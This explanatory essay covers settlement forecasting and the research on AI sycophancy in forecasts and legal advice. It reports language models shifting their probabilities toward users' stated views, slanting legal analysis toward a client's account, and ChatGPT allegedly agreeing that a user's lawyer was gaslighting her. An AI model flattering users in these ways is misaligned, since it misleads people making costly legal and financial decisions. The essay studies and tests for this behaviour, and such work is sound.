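A user who believed the chance of winning was 70% would also make a different demand. Trial would seem to be worth 220,000 dollars, and demands for 150,000, 200,000 and 250,000 would seem to be worth 178,000, 212,000 and 226,000, so the user would ask for 250,000. That mistake would cost only 6,000 dollars, because the two highest demands have similar true expected values. Overconfidence does far more damage when the other side has made a good offer.

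If both sides are overconfident, there may be no sum they can agree on. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant 60,000 dollars as well. If both sides put the user's chance of winning at 45%, the user gains from any settlement above 120,000 dollars and the defendant gains from any below 240,000. Now suppose the user puts it at 70% and the defendant puts it at 30%. The user wants at least 220,000 and the defendant will pay at most 180,000, so they go to trial and spend 120,000 dollars between them.

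With these figures, a settlement is possible only if the plaintiff's estimate is no more than 30 percentage points above the defendant's. That limit is the two sides' combined trial costs divided by the sum at stake (120,000 / 400,000), so lower trial costs leave less room for disagreement.

### What happened to people who refused

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, examined 2,054 California civil cases in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator decided the outcome. They counted a refusal as an error if the side that refused got a result no better than the offer it had turned down. The table gives their main results, taken from the copy of the study in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*.

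| Result | Share of cases | Defendant's last offer (average, dollars) | Plaintiff's last demand (average, dollars) | Award (average, dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff got no more than the offer | 61.2% | 48,700 | 565,800 | 5,700 |
| Award fell between offer and demand | 14.5% | 191,300 | 918,600 | 467,800 |
| Defendant paid at least the demand | 24.3% | 222,400 | 770,900 | 1,910,900 |

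Plaintiffs were wrong far more often than defendants, but their errors cost an average of $43,100, compared with $1.14 million for defendants' errors.

Kiser and colleagues' measure can easily count a good decision as an error, so the 61% is not proof that plaintiffs should have settled. The user in the settlement example is right to refuse 100,000 dollars, since trial is worth 120,000. The user will still lose 55% of the time, and the measure would count every one of those losses as an error.

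As a group, the plaintiffs in these cases may even have gained by refusing the defendants' offers. Weighting the table's rows by the number of cases gives an average award of about 536,000 dollars and an average offer of about 112,000. These figures leave out the plaintiffs' own trial costs. A minority of very large awards accounts for most of the difference, and the typical plaintiff who refused ended up worse off.

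The study also covers only disputes that failed to settle, and it relies partly on reports that lawyers chose to submit. It can't show whether a better forecast would have changed anyone's mind. Testing that would require giving forecasts to some disputants and withholding them from others.

### Forecasts in Mexico City's labor court

*Information and Bargaining through Agents* (Sadka, Seira and Woodruff, 2018) reports an experiment in Mexico City's labor court. Most plaintiffs there are dismissed workers who say their employer has not paid their legal severance, which is at least 90 days' wages. Both sides were overconfident. In the first round of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average and the firms' lawyers put theirs at 68%, which add up to 147%. The researchers' model estimated the workers' chance at 41%.

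The researchers built the main version of the model from 5,005 concluded cases, using facts available when a worker files, such as wage, length of service, weekly hours and the items claimed. The first round used an earlier version, built from about 2,000 cases in one division of the court. In randomly chosen cases, the researchers provided a one-page forecast based on the worker's details. In the first round, the page showed the chance of each possible ending, including settlement and a judgment that pays nothing, and how much workers typically received in each. A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the numbers.

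In the first round, 6% of cases without a forecast settled that day, compared with about 11% of those with one. In the second round, which covered only first hearings, the rate rose from 16% to about 20%. Taken alone, that second increase could be due to chance. A leaflet advertising the court's free conciliation service had no effect, so the numbers in the forecast seem to have had an effect beyond that of giving the parties attention.

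The increase came entirely from hearings that the worker attended, where the forecast raised same-day settlement by about 13 percentage points in both rounds combined. It had almost no effect when only the lawyer was there. The overall increase was much smaller because workers attended just 18% of hearings. About three and a half years later, the difference was still 11 points where the worker had been present, so the forecast had not merely brought forward settlements that would have happened anyway. In the published version of the study, Sadka and colleagues describe it as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing differences in information reduces delay.

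A third experiment gave a forecast to dismissed workers who had not yet hired a lawyer. Their average estimate fell by only six points, from 89%. Even so, the share who settled within two months without filing a lawsuit rose by 6.4 points, from 39%.

Such a small average change in belief could affect decisions because only 30% of the workers lowered their estimate at all. If nobody raised their estimate, those workers lowered theirs by about 20 points each, which could be enough to make an offer look acceptable. The sheet also gave workers an idea of how much money to expect, and 26% of them lowered that expectation.

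### Whether the workers were better off

The forecast mainly replaced defeats with settlements. In the first two rounds, cases with a forecast were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to settle and 7.3 percentage points less likely to end in a judgment that paid the worker nothing. The additional settlements were mostly for modest sums.

Sadka and colleagues also compared payouts, after subtracting lawyers' fees and discounting money that arrived later. The average payout did not change significantly, but workers who were present for the forecast did significantly better on a scale that gives more weight to differences between small payouts. This suggests that the forecast helped workers who would otherwise have received little or nothing, while a few others may have given up a large award.

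In the third experiment, workers who had received a forecast were less likely two months later to report trouble paying for food or basic services, but they were not significantly happier.

### Who has to hear the forecast

When a worker stayed home, their lawyer usually still received the forecast, but it made no difference, even years later. The lawyers apparently didn't pass it on, or not convincingly. Sadka and colleagues think the lawyers' incentives explain this. A private lawyer typically charged about 100 dollars to file a case and took 30% of whatever the worker recovered. The median lawyer in their survey had more than 30 cases and so could wait and lose some of them, while a dismissed worker had only one and needed the money soon. The forecast had an effect only among workers with private lawyers, which fits this explanation, although few workers in the study had a public one.

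A more innocent possible explanation is that some of the workers' lawyers did not believe the forecast, since they were as overconfident as the workers. Workers who attend hearings may also differ from those who don't, but the researchers got a similar result when they used randomly assigned hearing times to adjust for this.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that lawyers' incentives matter. In work published by the Mercatus Center, attorneys who didn't bear the cost of going to court settled less often. They got more money when they did settle, but their clients were worse off overall.

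A forecast should therefore reach the person who makes the decision and bears its consequences. In an American lawsuit, that is the client, who has the final say on any settlement. An assistant that helps a lawyer value a claim should offer a version that includes the chance of losing and the value of the fallback, and that the lawyer can send to the client unchanged. The same applies when a purchasing manager or a ministry aide asks on someone else's behalf. The person asking may even have incentives that conflict with the decision-maker's interests. For example, a manager who gets a bonus for closing deals may not pass on a forecast that favors holding out.

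### When both sides ask similar models

In the first round in Mexico City, both sides received the same sheet, but two people who separately ask the same commercial assistant about their dispute will get different forecasts because they give it different accounts. The plaintiff's account might produce a 60% chance that the plaintiff wins, and the defendant's account a 35% chance. With the trial costs assumed earlier, they could still settle, but only for a sum between 180,000 and 200,000 dollars. Each side might also become more stubborn, believing that a neutral machine's forecast supports its position. If the assistant's forecasts also favor the person asking, they will be even further apart.

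A shared forecast is more promising. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) presents a theoretical model in which parties who are both too optimistic about the judge settle as soon as public information about the case arrives. In the experiments published by the Mercatus Center, parties also settled more often when both had more information about the case. To approximate these conditions, the two sides could agree on a common file, submit it to one AI model and both read the forecast. Each side would still have reason to keep damaging documents out of the file.

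Parties who agree about the odds must also decide how to divide the gain from settling. If both accept the 45% estimate, any settlement between 120,000 and 240,000 dollars is better for each of them than a trial. A defendant who can guess what the assistant told the user might offer 125,000 dollars and wait. The user can tell from their fallback value that this offer beats going to trial, but they need the forecast of what the defendant would accept to judge whether the defendant would pay more.

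Similar models can also share an error. Suppose both sides' assistants put the user's chance of winning at 30% when it is really 45%. The settlement range becomes 60,000 to 180,000 dollars. If the parties split the difference, the user gets 120,000, 60,000 less than the middle of the correct range. Because the case settles, no verdict will reveal the mistake.

Something like this could happen in Mexico City. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions carry forward any bias in past outcomes. Workers often recover less than they are legally owed because they can't prove wages paid in cash, or because firms hide their assets. A forecast that accurately predicts these low payments helps a worker decide today. But if every worker and firm treated the forecast as the fair price of a claim, it could help keep the payments low.

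### When refusing is the better choice

Settlement was especially valuable to the Mexican workers. Lawsuits that went to judgment took years, and more than half of the workers who won collected nothing. The median worker also preferred money now to money later so strongly that the researchers discounted future payments by 50% a year. A company that can wait and is suing a defendant who will certainly pay gives up more than they did by settling for a low sum. A company that expects fifty similar claims may sensibly fight the first one to discourage the rest.

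Some users are also too pessimistic. Suppose the user in the settlement example put their chance of winning at 27%, the average estimate of the most pessimistic lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study. Trial would seem to be worth 48,000 dollars, so the user would accept an offer of 60,000. At the true 45%, trial is worth 120,000 dollars, so they would lose 60,000 by accepting, as much as the overconfident user loses by refusing 180,000. An accurate forecast would lead the pessimistic user to hold out and the overconfident user to settle, so a company that judged its adviser by the number of disputes settled would reward it for advising the pessimistic user to accept too little.

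## When the assistant leans toward the user's story

Users usually say what they expect when they ask for a forecast. The plaintiff in the settlement example might write, "I'm sure they'll take $200,000. What do you think?" Suppose the assistant would have answered 40% without the first sentence and answers 50% with it. The user has dealt with the defendant for years, so their confidence may be evidence, and a good forecaster would use it. But the assistant may also be sycophantic, meaning it shifts its answer toward what the user believes or wants by more than the evidence warrants.

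One conversation can't show which of these happened. To find out, a tester has to attribute the same opinion to different people and compare the answers.

### How BASIL separates evidence from deference

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *BASIL*. They showed language models part of a conversation and asked how likely it was to end in a particular way. Some conversations were negotiations over the price of second-hand goods or how to divide camping supplies. In two other tasks, they asked the models whether an action was moral and whether a behavior was socially acceptable.

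Each question included a piece of evidence meant to make the outcome more likely, such as both speakers being willing to compromise. The models saw it in three versions:

- **No opinion:** "Suppose we know that both speakers are willing to compromise."
- **A third party's opinion:** "Emma believes they will reach a deal because both speakers are willing to compromise."
- **The user's opinion:** the same sentence, with "I believe" in place of "Emma believes".

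If the forecast rises between the first version and the second, the model may just be giving reasonable weight to another person's view. The second and third versions differ only in whose opinion it is, so Atwell and colleagues count a rise between them as sycophancy.

They measure each step as a change in log-odds:

ln[p₂ / (1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)],

where p₁ is the forecast before the step and p₂ the forecast after it. Percentage points would be misleading here. Going from 1% to 5% is a much larger change of mind than going from 50% to 54%, and log-odds reflect that.

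A second measure asks whether the forecast follows from the model's other answers. The model states how likely the outcome X is before any evidence, and how likely the evidence E would be if X happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the forecast that the model should make:

P*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) (1 − P(X))].

This is the calculation that lowered the chance of acceptance from 40% to 36% after the angry email. Suppose a model supplies those inputs but answers 38% when nobody has expressed an opinion and 44% when the user expects acceptance. Its answers differ from 36% by two and eight points. For each version, Atwell and colleagues square the errors, average them over all questions, and take the square root. They then compare the results.

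Both measures can be used while a dispute is still open, because neither requires knowing the outcome. But a model can be consistent with its own bad estimates, so a good result on the second measure doesn't mean the model is accurate.

### What the shifts amount to

The table shows the average shifts across all three tasks, since Atwell and colleagues give no separate figure for negotiations. The last column applies the total shift to a 40% forecast. (The two steps don't add up exactly to the published totals.)

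| Model | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's | Total | A 40% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 | 44% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.294 | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 | 54% |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.641 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | −0.042 | 1.163 | 1.161 | 68% |

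The log-odds of 40% are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. Adding 0.152 gives −0.253, or 44%. Adding 0.551 instead gives 0.146, or 54%.

Every model shifted significantly further toward the user's opinion than toward a third party's. The two Llama models barely shifted for the third party but did for the user, which looks like deference. GPT-4o mini shifted mostly because somebody had an opinion, whoever it was. The effect of adding a third party's opinion is harder to interpret than the effect of making that opinion the user's, because adding it also changes the evidence from a known fact into something that Emma says.

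Even a small shift can change the user's decision when a forecast is near a threshold. If the right forecast for the 200,000-dollar demand were 30%, Claude Haiku's shift would raise it to 33%, just above the 32.5% threshold for making that demand. Larger shifts could distort the user's estimated chance of winning at trial even more. The 3B Llama model's shift would raise a 45% chance to 59%, and Mistral's would raise it to 61%, which is above the 60% threshold for refusing the defendant's 180,000-dollar offer.

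Whether a shift is too large depends on how much the user knows. A shift in log-odds is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so Claude Haiku's shift amounts to a ratio of 1.16 for the user's opinion, and the 3B Llama model's to 1.73. Suppose 70% of plaintiffs whose demands succeed felt sure of success beforehand, as did 60% of those whose demands fail. The ratio is then 1.17, and Claude Haiku's four-point shift would be about right. The Llama model's shift would be right only if users were much better than that at telling which demands will succeed, which is hard to believe given how much people overrate their own side.

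The user's opinion had a mixed effect on consistency. It usually increased the error when a model was already overreacting to the evidence, but when a model was reacting too little, it pushed the model toward the right answer by accident. For Claude Haiku, the two effects nearly canceled, so a developer who looked only at the average error would think the user's opinion had done no harm.

### Training a model to hold its forecast

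Atwell and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. The first corrects the probabilities after the model produces them. It adjusts the model's starting estimates to match how often the outcomes occurred, then scales the odds of later forecasts by the same factor. If the model's starting estimate is 50% for deals that close 40% of the time, its starting odds are 1 and should be 0.67. A later forecast of 60%, or odds of 1.5, then becomes 1.5 × 0.67 = 1, or 50%.

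The correction made the models more consistent but hardly changed their sycophancy scores. It multiplies the odds by the same number whether or not the user has given an opinion, so the gap between the forecasts with and without that opinion stays the same on the log-odds scale. An adviser can therefore be calibrated on average and still give optimistic users forecasts that are too optimistic.

The second remedy is further training, which Atwell and colleagues tried on the 1B Llama model. In one version, the model learned from 600 of its own most consistent forecasts to give the same number in all three conditions. In the other, it saw pairs of forecasts and learned to prefer the one closer to Bayes' rule. The total shift fell from 1.161 to 0.776 with the first version and 0.696 with the second, so a 40% forecast would still become 59% or 57%.

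The first version cut the extra weight on the user's opinion from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657. The model had apparently become more likely to follow anyone's opinion. When the researchers instead sampled five forecasts per question, this version's total shift was larger than the untrained model's. The preference training reduced the total shift under both methods.

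These results come from one very small model, and its training rewarded agreement with its own estimates. Training on resolved outcomes would also reward correct estimates.

### Is it trying to please?

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people tend to rate agreement highly, so models trained on their ratings learned to seek approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this overstates the user's role. In their view, models revise their answers in response to whatever they read, and sycophancy occurs when they give too much weight to a weakly supported claim.

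The researchers gave two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a plausible wrong answer was right. The models followed this claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The user still had more influence than a neutral third party, which agrees with the BASIL results.

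Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience, telling the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This is good evidence that the models weren't working out what would please the person reading. It is weaker evidence about where the behavior came from, because a habit that a model picked up while training for approval could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

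Reducing sycophancy may make a model too reluctant to change its answers. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the claim, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. The model had first answered half of these questions wrongly, and on those the claim was correct, so Opus often rejected correct claims.

Instructions not to defer to the user had the same side effect. The more they reduced a model's deference, the more they reduced its response to reliable sources. When the researchers set 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models, the models also accepted fewer valid corrections. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. Steering against sycophancy reduced agreement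 with true statements by 30% when the question was neutrally worded.

An assistant advising on a lawsuit shouldn't accept that tradeoff, because users often know more about the other side than any document contains, whereas they have no special knowledge of exam questions.

### How agreement entrenches a belief

A sycophantic assistant can mislead even a user who reasons well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this with a simple model in which a person forms a hypothesis, tells it to an assistant, and receives an example. If the assistant picks examples because they fit the hypothesis, they are no evidence of whether it is true. But a person who thinks the assistant is drawing examples fairly will grow more confident with each one, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

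Suppose the plaintiff, who correctly puts the chance of winning at 45%, asks for similar cases and receives three that plaintiffs won. If the plaintiff believes each of these is twice as likely to turn up when their own case is strong, the odds rise from 0.82 to 0.82 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 6.5, an 87% chance. But if the assistant would have found three such cases for anyone who sounded hopeful, each multiplier should have been 1 and the chance is still 45%, even if all three cases are real and correctly described.

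Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their best guess and received another sequence. With randomly chosen sequences, 29.5% found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving normally, 5.9% did, about the same as with a chatbot told to confirm every guess (8.4%). The normal chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the deliberately sycophantic ones did.

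Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. When a chatbot was told to praise participants, but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% of them found the rule, which was no worse than with the normal chatbot. More people dropped out of the random condition than the others, which may have raised its success rate a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap that large.

The puzzle took about five minutes with nothing at stake, whereas a plaintiff may consult an assistant for months. An assistant that lists precedents should therefore say how it chose them.

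### Personal conflicts and legal advice

An assistant can also take the user's side by leaving the other person out. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed conflicts from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was much less likely to suggest considering their point of view. According to Batista and Griffiths, people who had used it were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted it more and rated it as less biased.

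Leaving out the other person is a serious fault in an adviser whose job is to predict what that person will do. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls this mirroring of the user's viewpoint "perspective sycophancy", which is broader than simple agreement.

Legal training does not stop a model from leaning toward the user's story. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found that they often accepted the client's account as the premise of their analysis and then used real legal knowledge to support it. The paper calls the result "professionally packaged error". *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) likewise argues that the main risk in legal work is selective inclusion and omission of facts, not flattery. An answer slanted in this way is harder for a user to notice than praise.

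Nippon Life (2026), an insurer, is suing OpenAI in the United States over the help ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the company in January 2024. According to the complaint, she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening the case, and he replied that she had signed a release and it could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT allegedly agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case, using ChatGPT to draft the request. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit", but dozens more filings followed.

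These are the insurer's allegations, and she was already unhappy with the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI told the court that she was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do it, RTÉ reports. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. The case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026) described the arguments in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. It concerns interference with a contract, misuse of the courts and practicing law without a license, so a ruling may do little to clarify how candid an assistant has to be.

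If the complaint is accurate, though, it shows how a correct forecast can be overlooked. A qualified source had told Dela Torre that the court would not reopen the matter. But she asked ChatGPT about the lawyer's manner, and an assistant can validate someone's feelings without considering what a judge will do. A test that checks only whether a model changes its factual answers would miss this. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with this kind of validation, so fixing one may not fix the other.

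### The side-swap test

Anyone can check an assistant for this kind of bias by asking about the same dispute as each party. The tester writes out the facts once, in the third person, and changes only one sentence, from "I am the plaintiff" to "I am the defendant." The question must also stay the same. "What is the chance that the plaintiff wins?" works because it should get the same answer both times, whereas the correct answer to "Will I win?" depends on which side the user is on.

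Suppose the assistant tells the plaintiff that an outcome is 52% likely and tells the defendant that the same outcome is 38% likely. In log-odds these are 0.08 and −0.49, a gap of 0.57. If the assistant leans equally toward whoever is asking, its forecast without the lean is 45%, which corresponds to the midpoint of −0.20. We can check that assumption by having someone with no stake in the dispute ask the same question.

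Swapping sides is awkward when the question is whether the defendant will accept 200,000 dollars, because a defendant doesn't need an assistant to predict the defendant's own decision. The tester can instead reverse the user's hopes by writing one version from a plaintiff who wants to settle and another from a plaintiff who would rather have a trial.

The order of the material can distort the comparison. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of models' decisions in legal disputes, depending on the model. A tester should therefore keep the order fixed while swapping sides, then repeat the test with the order reversed, and run each version several times.

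*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) seems to be the closest published test. The researchers added opposite opinions to the same question and compared the models' answers. In one task, people had posted to ask whether they had behaved badly in a conflict, and the researchers appended a line such as "I'm certain" that the poster was, or was not, at fault. All six models leaned toward the stated view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the poster at fault about a third more often when the opinion was against the poster than when it was in the poster's favor, and Mistral Large 3 did so more than three times as often.

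Telling a model not to be sycophantic was unreliable, and it made one Llama model worse. A better method was to have the model consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, then answer from general knowledge, and then give a final answer. This is close to having the assistant run a side-swap on itself. On debate questions, the method reduced the bias to near zero in most models, and Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence.

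The test should also use several phrasings. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less, but it agreed 14 points more when the user added "maybe?". Stating a choice plainly ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Newer models seem to resist the phrase "right?" more than they resist the user's preference. A plaintiff who writes "they'll accept, right?" could therefore get a more pessimistic forecast than one who writes "I've decided to ask for 200,000," although both want the same answer.

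An assistant that gives everyone a 50% chance passes the side-swap test, so only outcomes can show whether its forecasts are any good. The test also uses the same file both times, so if the user left out the phone call in which they approved the late delivery, both versions will omit it.

### Discounting what the user knows

An assistant can fail in the other direction by treating everything the user says as wishful thinking. Bhalla and Gligorić found that Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned against confident users on debate questions. It answered yes less than half as often when the user was certain the answer was yes as when the user was certain it was no. Counterfactual reasoning, which helped other models, made it lean slightly further against the user. An assistant that leans this way is no more independent than one that agrees, since the user's tone still influences its answer.

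In a dispute, this failure wastes evidence. Suppose the user says that the defendant's finance director told them last week that the board wants the lawsuit resolved before it sells the company. If 30% of defendants who later accept reveal something like this, and only 10% of those who refuse do, the likelihood ratio is 3. The chance that the defendant accepts 200,000 dollars rises from 40% to 67%. Applying the same ratio to the other demands raises the chance for 250,000 dollars from 20% to 43%. Demanding 250,000 dollars then becomes the best choice by a small margin, worth about 176,000 dollars on average, compared with 173,000 for demanding 200,000. An assistant that dismissed the remark as optimism would advise the user to ask for too little.

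BASIL's comparison would not catch this mistake because it treats a user and a randomly named third party as equally well informed. That is reasonable when both are reading someone else's conversation, but a party to a dispute has met the people involved. A model that gave that party's word no more weight than a stranger's would forecast badly but still score well on BASIL's comparison.

The assistant can separate what the user observed from what they concluded. "I'm sure they'll settle" is a conclusion, and most plaintiffs would say something similar. The finance director's remark is an observation, and the assistant can ask who said it, when, and whether the director might have wanted the user to hear it. To use the remark without pretending to have verified it, the assistant can then give two probabilities, such as 40% without the remark and 67% if the user has reported it accurately.

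### What the published rules require

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should not be sycophantic. Anthropic asks Claude to give honest opinions even when people won't like them, and counts deliberate vagueness as a failure of honesty. Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly, as long as it doesn't mislead. An adviser whose forecast is 20% would break the rule against vagueness if it answered "it could go either way" to avoid disappointing the user, even though that answer isn't false.

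OpenAI's rule is closer to being testable. On objective questions, the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its position solely to agree with the user. The side-swap test checks almost exactly this. The word "solely" allows the model to take the finance director's remark into account, but neither company specifies how much weight a user's bare opinion deserves.

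American lawyers have had a similar duty for much longer. Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states use as a template for their own, requires a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and give candid advice. The official comment says that a lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale, but should give candid advice even if the client won't like it. A lawyer who breaks a state's version of the rule can face discipline, whereas the companies wrote their own rules and judge for themselves whether their models follow them.

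Under the same comment, lawyers don't usually have to volunteer advice, but they may have to when they know that a client is about to do something likely to have serious legal consequences. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly share relevant information by default. Suppose the user only asks the assistant to draft a letter refusing the 180,000 dollars. An assistant that has read the file and puts the chance of winning at 45% should write the letter, but also tell the user that refusing will cost them about 60,000 dollars on average.

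## How to state the forecast, its reasons and its gaps

An assistant that estimates a 40% chance that the defendant will accept a demand for 200,000 dollars could give the user that number, a range such as 30% to 50%, a phrase such as "unlikely", or a ranked list of what the defendant might do. The form matters because 200,000 dollars is the best demand only if its chance of acceptance is above 32.5%, and some of these forms don't show whether the forecast is above that threshold.

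### Phrases such as "unlikely"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds they meant. Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds and was alarmed. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

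Kent proposed a chart that tied five phrases to numbers, but many of his colleagues ignored it, laughed at it or attacked it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, reports an early CIA survey that found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other phrases.

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale for stating likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, set it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven phrases, each with a synonym. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The table shows where the forecasts from the settlement dispute would fall on the scale.

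| Phrase | Range | Forecasts in the settlement dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Defendant accepts 200,000 (40%) or 250,000 (20%, on the border) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | User wins at trial (45%, on the border) |
| Likely | 55–80% | Defendant accepts 150,000 (60%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |

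If an adviser says only that the defendant is "unlikely" to accept a demand for 200,000 dollars and "unlikely" to accept one for 250,000, the user might as well ask for the larger sum. "Likely" is also too vague to help the user decide whether to refuse the defendant's offer of 180,000 dollars. Refusing makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 60%, and "likely" could mean 56% or 79%.

Other organizations define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel. The 60% forecast for the smallest demand is "likely" under ICD 203 but not under the food authority's or the climate panel's scale. On Kent's chart, it is at the top of the range for "chances about even".

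Most readers don't know any of these scales. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each statement conveyed. People's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only the phrases, and by 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up hardly helped, because fewer than half of the participants opened them. So a company that defined "likely" on a help page would probably do little to change how readers interpret it.

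People on average took "unlikely" to mean about 29%. If the assistant calls its 40% forecast "unlikely", and the user takes that to mean 29% but understands the other two forecasts correctly, the user will demand $250,000 instead of $200,000. Answers also varied more for "unlikely" than for "likely".

An assistant could try to learn what each user means by probability words such as "likely". *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that several reviews found each person reads such phrases fairly consistently, though people differ. Other studies dispute this, because the same person may read a phrase differently in another context.

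The wording of a probability can also imply a recommendation. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of being effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. An assistant could please a hopeful plaintiff without saying anything false by choosing "there's some possibility they'll accept" over "it's quite uncertain that they'll accept".

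### Numbers, ranges and ranked lists

Numbers avoid most of these problems. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) found that readers understood the intended probability better from numbers, with or without phrases, than from phrases alone. "There's about a 40% chance they'll agree, so they'll probably refuse" is therefore a good way for an assistant to state a forecast.

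Putting "about" before a number and adding a sentence on where it comes from should answer most of the usual objection, which is that a number looks more scientific than it is. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when their director had them add numbers to their phrases, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, the analysts got used to the numbers over the eight-year trial, and the numbers drew more attention to the judgments.

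Numbers are also harder to slant. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, told 500 people the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had each send a message about it to someone who had to guess that chance. When senders earned more for an accurate guess, 14% preferred a phrase to a number. When they earned more for a guess that was too high or too low, that share rose by 25 percentage points. Most senders with this incentive were unwilling to state a false number, but a word like "probable" let them exaggerate without quite lying. The exaggeration misled receivers, who guessed about 23 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Telling receivers about the incentive did not fully protect them. Academics reporting research findings to policymakers behaved similarly to the senders.

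A model trained on users' approval has a similar incentive, though the experiment doesn't show that models respond to it as people do. Requiring a number at least makes it possible to measure any slant.

Ranges gave senders the same excuse, and those with a reason to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to choose a ten-point range over a single number. Ranges can also be ambiguous. In "unlikely (20–45%)", the range defines the word but doesn't show how uncertain the analyst is, so *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* suggests that analysts could drop the phrase and give a range that expresses their own uncertainty. For a plaintiff choosing a demand, the assistant should give a single number and, if it adds a range, explain what would put the answer at each end.

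A ranked list without probabilities can be the most misleading way to present a forecast. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the defendant accepts 200,000 dollars, a 35% chance of a counter-offer, a 20% chance of refusal and a 5% chance of silence. Acceptance comes first on the list, although the defendant will probably not accept. If the assistant grouped the other three outcomes as "does not accept", acceptance would come last. The list is useful for preparing replies to each outcome, but only if it includes the percentages.

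Whether numbers or words earn more trust is less clear. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability and it happened, they kept more credibility if they had used a number. If the event didn't happen, those who had used words were more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the choice made no difference. An assistant that says "20%" rather than "unlikely" may therefore lose less trust if the event happens, but gain less if it doesn't. The study looked at forecasters in general, and users may judge an AI system differently.

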